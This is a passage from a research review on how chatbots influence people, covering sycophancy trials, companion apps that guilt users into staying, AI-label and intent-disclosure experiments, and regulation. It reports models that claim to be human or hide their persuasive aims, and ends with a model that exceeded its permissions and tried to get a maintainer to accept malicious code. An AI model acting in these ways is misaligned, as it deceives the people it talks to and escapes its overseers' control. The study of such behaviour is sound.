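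If AI conditions people, its effects should build up with use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this on 1,364 Americans over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Most participants had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics that involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support would matter.

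People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70. The two groups did not detectably differ in how much time they spent with other people.

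These results give the conditioning view only modest support. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster if the chatbot was sycophantic. But the shift towards asking it for advice appeared early and then persisted, instead of growing steadily. The differences were only about 0.2 standard deviations, and they appeared in how people rated their social lives, not in how they spent their time, although conditioning should change behaviour most.

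The experiment was not designed to show whether flattery brings people back, because participants earned a bonus for completing all 12 conversations. Dropout was not detectably lower among those with the sycophantic chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People can explain this preference, which makes it more like choosing agreeable company than like a hidden influence.

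### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps provide a character to befriend or date. Most earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular apps do when someone tries to leave. For each app, they had GPT-4o play the user 200 times, each time exchanging four messages with a character and then saying goodbye.

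In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some implied that the user was leaving too soon or that the character would suffer, and others hinted at something interesting still to come. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never did this.

De Freitas and colleagues treat the replies as a design choice that serves the companies' interests, but the audit can't show how the replies arose. A company may have asked for them, or training for longer conversations may have favoured them. Some of these apps also let users create their own characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to a goodbye whatever the company wants. Flourish's record at least shows that an app can avoid such replies.

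To find out whether the replies work, the researchers built an AI companion and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Everyone then said goodbye and got one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time, in seconds | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
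| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaint that the user had not answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that it needed the user | 42 | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The increase is this large mainly because people who got a friendly goodbye hardly stayed at all. Even the most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer.

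The hint kept people in the conversation through curiosity, while the other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. None of them worked by making the conversation enjoyable. Of the people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

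Replying to a user's goodbye in a way meant to keep them talking is manipulation, but it isn't much like operant conditioning. Conditioning strengthens the behaviour that comes just before a reward, so rewarding every goodbye would teach people to say goodbye more often. The tactic can also work only when people say goodbye, which they did in just 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets. In a later experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, so an app that prolongs a conversation this way may lose the user later.

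### Weeks of daily use

Two longer trials studied the effects of weeks of daily use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports one of them, a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people used ChatGPT every day. By the end, they scored slightly higher for emotional dependence on the chatbot and for problematic use. They also felt slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less.

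Everyone in the trial reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell how people would have changed without one. They mention holidays and the time of year as possible causes of the changes in loneliness and socialising. Participants also got $100 for completing the study, which makes it hard to use their attendance as evidence of a habit.

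In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness or relationships. The researchers paid both groups, so daily chatbot use is poor evidence of a habit.

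Some people may be more affected than the average suggests. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more, and those with a stronger wish for company tended to see it as more humanlike. These are correlations, so the wish for company may not have caused the difference. Participants were also assigned to Replika at random, and people who seek out a companion because they are lonely may get more from it.

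*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examines accounts by people who feel addicted to chatbots. Some wrote that they enjoyed talking to characters they admired, which the researchers class as positive reinforcement. Others used a chatbot to escape loneliness or stress, which is negative reinforcement because the reward is relief from something unpleasant. These accounts are good evidence that some users are distressed about their own behaviour, but weaker evidence that reinforcement caused it, since the same description fits someone who phones a friend whenever they feel lonely.

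### How well the comparison with conditioning fits

Skinner controlled all of his rats' food. A chatbot company controls what its chatbot writes, but users can get praise, companionship and answers elsewhere, including from a rival chatbot. An isolated person whose only confidant is a companion app is closer to the rats' position. Users can also condition chatbots. When a company trains a model on thumbs-up ratings, those ratings can be rewards in the technical sense, and the model's behaviour changes as a result. The evidence for this is currently much stronger than the evidence that chatbots condition their users.

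Operant conditioning also requires the reward to depend on what someone does. Facebook's best-known experiment on its users did not meet this requirement. For a week in January 2012, in an experiment covering 689,003 people, the company showed some users fewer positive or fewer negative posts without telling them. In 2014, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. They called this emotional contagion, but people may have matched the tone around them without feeling any different.

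The study caused an outcry because nobody had knowingly agreed to take part. It remains a useful comparison because participants were using Facebook for their own purposes. Like the hidden arguments about basic income, the hidden change to the feed had a very small effect in ordinary use. But the change was not operant conditioning, because what people saw did not depend on how they behaved.

A chatbot's replies depend on what the user does, but it answers every message, whereas a slot machine pays out only on some plays. Habits learned when every action is rewarded, such as pressing a lever that always delivers food, tend to fade quickly once the rewards stop. The quality of a chatbot's answers does vary, though, and someone who keeps rephrasing a question in the hope of a brilliant reply is behaving a little more like a gambler. None of these studies measured how such variation affects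 how people use chatbots.

The studies also don show much about persistence. Someone who keeps using a chatbot after a study ends may do so because it is still as rewarding as before. A test of extinction would have to keep the app available and remove what people liked about it. Something like this happened when Replika removed its erotic roleplay, and De Freitas and colleagues note that users reacted with something like grief. That reaction suggests attachment to a particular character, which a schedule of rewards does not explain very well.

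The analogy with conditioning is weakest for opinions. A chatbot that praises whatever people say gives them a reason to keep talking to it, but doesn't move them towards a new view. To change opinions by reward, it would have to respond more warmly when a user leaned one way than the other, much as Joel Greenspoon murmured approval after plural nouns. None of the chatbot experiments described here did this, so the claim that AI conditions people to hold certain opinions is still only a metaphor.

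### Testing the effect of well-timed praise

Researchers could test this with something harmless, such as whether praise makes people choose more vegetarian recipes. Volunteers would agree to use a meal-planning chatbot that might try to influence them. For half of them, the chatbot would reply especially warmly after they chose a vegetarian recipe. Each of the others would be paired with someone from that half and get warm replies at the same moments as their partner, whatever they had chosen.

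Both halves would then get equal praise, but only one would get it for choosing vegetarian food. Rescorla used similar reasoning when he gave some rats as many shocks without the tone as with it. The timing of the praise would be responsible if only the people praised for vegetarian choices changed what they ate, but not if both halves changed equally.

The researchers could also vary whether praise followed every vegetarian choice or only some, then stop the praise and the payments while leaving the chatbot available. Going by Skinner's results, people who had been praised unpredictably should keep up their new choices for longer. The researchers would also need to interview participants to distinguish those who had been conditioned without noticing from those who had decided to please the chatbot. Many of Greenspoon's successors found that their volunteers had been trying to work out what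 the experimenter wanted.

In April 2025, OpenAI inadvertently carried out a crude version of the withdrawal when it replaced a flattering model with a less flattering one for all ChatGPT users in about a day. Its account gives no figures for how much people used ChatGPT before and after. Such figures could show whether people missed the flattery, although they had received it for only a few days, which is little time to form a habit.

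## Disclosure, detection and legal limits

Knowing about the influence probably does little to break a habit, but it could help more against arguments with a hidden purpose, because people can discount an argument once they know why they are hearing it. However, the usual legal remedy is only to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

### Disclosing the machine and disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a disclosure of the chatbot's aim. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the European Union's rule on identifying chatbots took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6, and presented the chat as campaign outreach. They chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in the 19-model study by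 Hackenburg and colleagues. They also reused that study's most effective instruction, which told the chatbot to argue with facts and not to reveal its goal.

All the groups used the same chatbot. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner that stayed on screen during the chat. For the last group, the card also warned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and not to admit that it was trying to persuade them. It named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the instructions.

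People's opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position with no disclosure, 13.1 points when it was labelled as AI, and 6.3 points when they also knew its aim and instructions. Adjusted for people's starting views, the label's effect was 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.1), so it protected people little, if at all.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they didn't need it to know they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to one, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. People can probably recognise an AI by its fluent, well-informed replies that arrive in seconds.

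Disclosing the aim halved the effect, but the remaining shift of 6.3 points was close to what professional canvassers achieved in the debater study, though on different issues. Disclosure also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has a reason not to disclose its aim unless the law requires it.

The experiment can't show which part of the longer card reduced persuasion. The line about concealment may have made the campaign look sinister, and an honest campaign's card would not include it. Some participants may also have changed their minds but been reluctant to say so after being warned that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, but their method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the average, which makes the results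 look more uniform. They also acknowledge that people may stop noticing such a card after seeing it many times.

### Resistance to recognised persuasion

In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed an explanation that fits these results. People learn over the years how persuaders work, and they use this knowledge once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. They might look for flaws or ask what the other person stands to gain. If this explanation is right, a disclosure should help only when it tells people something they have not already worked out.

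Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who also knew the chatbot's aim scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of how far they recognised the persuasion attempt. They also silently argued back more, by 0.49 points, but were not detectably angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after measuring opinions, so they can't be sure that resistance caused the smaller shift in opinion.

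People may need more prompting to argue back against an AI than against a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They apparently saw little point in arguing with it. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones.

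If this is right, an AI label could slightly increase persuasion among people who would otherwise have assumed they were talking to a human. Other experiments have not found this effect. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether or not people thought it was an AI, and Chen and colleagues found the same for an argument about college fees. The results may differ because people argue less when the subject matters little to them, as with the best time to exercise, but nobody has tested this directly.

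Arguing with a chatbot is also a poor way to find out whether it is right. An MIT Sloan article describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned a model's answers to a business problem. The model defended its original answer more strongly the harder they challenged it. The article recommends checking a model's answers outside the chat. This should work against hidden persuasion too, provided the other source does not share the model's slant.

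### Warnings and accusations of bias

Unlike disclosure of intent, a general warning does not require the operator to admit anything. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that AI can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt it to persuade or manipulate. People discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. In both, the chatbot usually argued against the person's own view.

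Overall, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, and the researchers could not detect a difference between them. Both estimates are imprecise, so naming the side may still help a little. The general warning may work because it mentions a possible hidden motive, which an AI label does not.

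The warning had no detectable effect on people's trust in AI generally. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But they tested only chatbots that were trying to persuade, so they don't know whether the warning would also make people learn less from an honest one.

There is some reason to expect that they would. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked ChatGPT to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed it to stay truthful. Beforehand, some people read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats).

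This message reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned their misconception fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw the message wrote more and argued back more, much like those who knew the chatbot's aim in the British experiment, but here they were resisting accurate information. The message could make the same company look biased towards either party, so it worked whether or not it was fair. A politician who wants supporters to ignore an inconvenient fact could use the same tactic.

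A warning is more useful when slanted chatbots are common. Suppose one conversation in 50 is slanted, and a warning halves the effect of honest and slanted chatbots alike. It would then halve the damage in that one conversation, but also what people learn in the other 49. This could still be worthwhile if the slanted conversation concerned an election and the rest concerned trivia, but it is a reason not to put a strong warning on every answer. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate is more selective, since this weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories much more than its case against them. However, the operator has to be willing to give that instruction.

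Most warnings in these experiments came moments before the conversation, but people can also be trained further in advance. In 1961 William McGuire suggested that hearing a weak version of an argument could help people resist stronger versions later, much as a vaccine protects against a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review which found that such training also protects people against arguments it did not cover. Researchers have shown about 5.4 million YouTube users short videos on manipulation techniques such as scapegoating. However, recognising scapegoating would not help much against a chatbot that calmly lists true facts that support only one side.

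Disclosing intent may also work less well when people have asked for advice, since labelling the sponsored books had no clear effect in the book experiment.

### Chatbots that hide what they are

AI labels are more useful where people don't know whether they are talking to an AI, as on Reddit or a telephone helpline. However, developers who build a service on top of a model can leave out the label. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model itself should say that it is an AI whenever someone asks directly. The model could still play a character, such as a girlfriend or a pirate, at other times.

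In a text-based test of six models, most nearly always disclosed that they were AI when given an ordinary instruction to be helpful. When the instruction gave them a human character to play, most did so less than half the time. When it also told them not to say they were AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a rule to always disclose when asked raised this rate, but it stayed below 25%.

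*RealityTest* (2026), a later test from the same institute, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), collected 3,152 questions written by real people in five languages. It put the direct ones to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13% of cases and its newer GPT-5.1 in 86%, while all of Google's models were near the bottom. AISI's summary of *RealityTest* reports that adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27%.

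These figures count evasive answers as failures to disclose, so they don't show how often models lied. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* gives clearer evidence of lying. Seven of eight flagship models claimed to be human when this helped with a task, although nobody had told them to. All eight concealed that they were AI when instructed to.

Even a perfectly honest model would protect only people who ask. Just 31% of questions in the *RealityTest* survey were direct. People were especially reluctant to ask in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to treat disclosure as a rule that no instruction can override, or adding a filter that catches questions about identity. But someone running a freely available model could remove the filter or retrain the model.

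### Checking answers from outside

Outsiders can test for a slant by asking a chatbot many questions and comparing the answers. They might swap the names of the parties in a question, repeat the questions every week, or compare several companies' chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a 2025 report that the US government would require companies to measure political bias in AI they sell to federal agencies. These tests work best when the slant is broad and appears every time someone asks.

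They work less well on a narrow one. In *RealityTest*, the wording of a question explained 26% of the variation in text models' disclosure, compared with 18% for the choice of model, so an auditor who uses a few standard questions could get a misleading result. A company could also limit a slant to certain users. If one account in 1,000 got the hidden instruction, an auditor with 100 randomly chosen accounts would have only about a 10% chance of including even one:

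1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Auditors must also decide what an unslanted answer looks like. A chatbot may cite more evidence for one side because it is biased or because that side has more evidence. The cleanest test is to compare the chatbot's answers with and without its instruction, but outsiders can't do this. Published instructions help only if they are complete, and xAI's apparently were not. Even complete instructions would not reveal a slant added in post-training.

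Auditors with access to the company's systems could check which instructions were running on a given day, whether some users got different ones, and what the company rewarded during training. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because such disclosures depend on what the operator reports. But auditors might see private conversations or trade secrets, and a government that appointed them could pressure companies towards its own idea of neutrality.

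### A hidden political instruction under current law

The owner of a popular chatbot could secretly tell it to argue against a tax whenever users mention money, much as Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued about basic income. European law would probably not stop this if the arguments were accurate and users knew they were talking to an AI.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The owner already complies. John (2026), in *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*, puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article also requires labels on some AI-generated content, but Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, notes that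 publishers can qualify for exemptions. These rules don't require anyone to reveal why a chatbot favours one side.

Article 5 of the same law deals with manipulation directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

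An assistant that secretly steered distressed people towards harmful ways of coping, as Sabour and colleagues' assistant did in imaginary dilemmas, could plausibly meet the conditions. The chatbot that argues against a tax probably would not. A court might accept that hiding the owner's aim was deceptive, but it would also have to find that accurate arguments had impaired people's judgement and that a changed opinion about a tax was a significant harm. If the chatbot moved one voter in 100, it could decide a close election without seriously harming any single user. The article also covers harm to groups, but it is uncertain how courts would apply that to an election.

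Without the high threshold, the ban might cover a charity's appeal or a chatbot that persuades someone to see a doctor. The drawback is that an authority would have to prove harm, but the experiments on hidden persuasion mostly measure small average changes in opinion.

The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, come closest to what worked in the British experiment. Advertisers must identify political advertisements and name the sponsor. If they used personal data to choose the audience, they must also explain the main criteria. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. They propose applying the same approach to chatbots, which would mean telling users who wants to persuade them and of what.

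In the United States, California's BOT Act of 2018 makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that discloses that it is a bot complies, so the law would cover some undisclosed accounts but not a slanted chatbot that everyone knows is an AI. California and New York have since passed laws that require companion chatbots to make clear that they are not human. These requirements also concern identity. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls apply to calls with AI-generated voices. A duty to disclose political aims would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech.

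Consumer law in both the EU and the United States already restricts advertising that poses as independent advice, so a real shop that copied the book experiment's secret promotion would risk legal trouble. The law is therefore stricter about hidden commercial motives than about hidden political ones, such as a motive for criticising a tax, even though covert political persuasion could affect many more people.

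### What AI companies promise

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed their safety policies on persuasion in opposite directions. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, which have led to the account bans described earlier. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could use to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

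Anthropic relies more on the character it tries to give its models. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test resembles the intent disclosure that worked in Britain, except that Claude applies it to itself and the user may never learn of it.

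A severe-harm threshold like Google DeepMind's could miss small slants that reach many people, and rules about behaviour work only if the model follows them. Wynne observes that disclosure laws, companies' specifications for their models and their usage policies share the principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI, yet every model tested broke it on request. In the British experiment, GPT-5.6 followed an instruction to persuade people without telling them. It refused on only one of the 60 positions, a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", and only in five of ten trial runs. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr softened the wording, it complied every time, so the refusals seem to have been about the policy rather than the concealment.

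Company policies also do little to restrain the company itself, which can rewrite them. Outsiders could at least test whether a company keeps its promises. They could give its chatbot a hidden aim, have people ask whether anyone has told it to favour a side, and publish how often it answers honestly, as AISI did for questions about identity.

A legal duty to disclose intent would close the largest gap, but it assumes that somebody intended the influence. A chatbot may learn to please or mislead users without anyone planning it, as GPT-4o did with flattery. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A label stating the operator's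 purpose would not have warned the maintainer, because the operator had not authorised the attempt.
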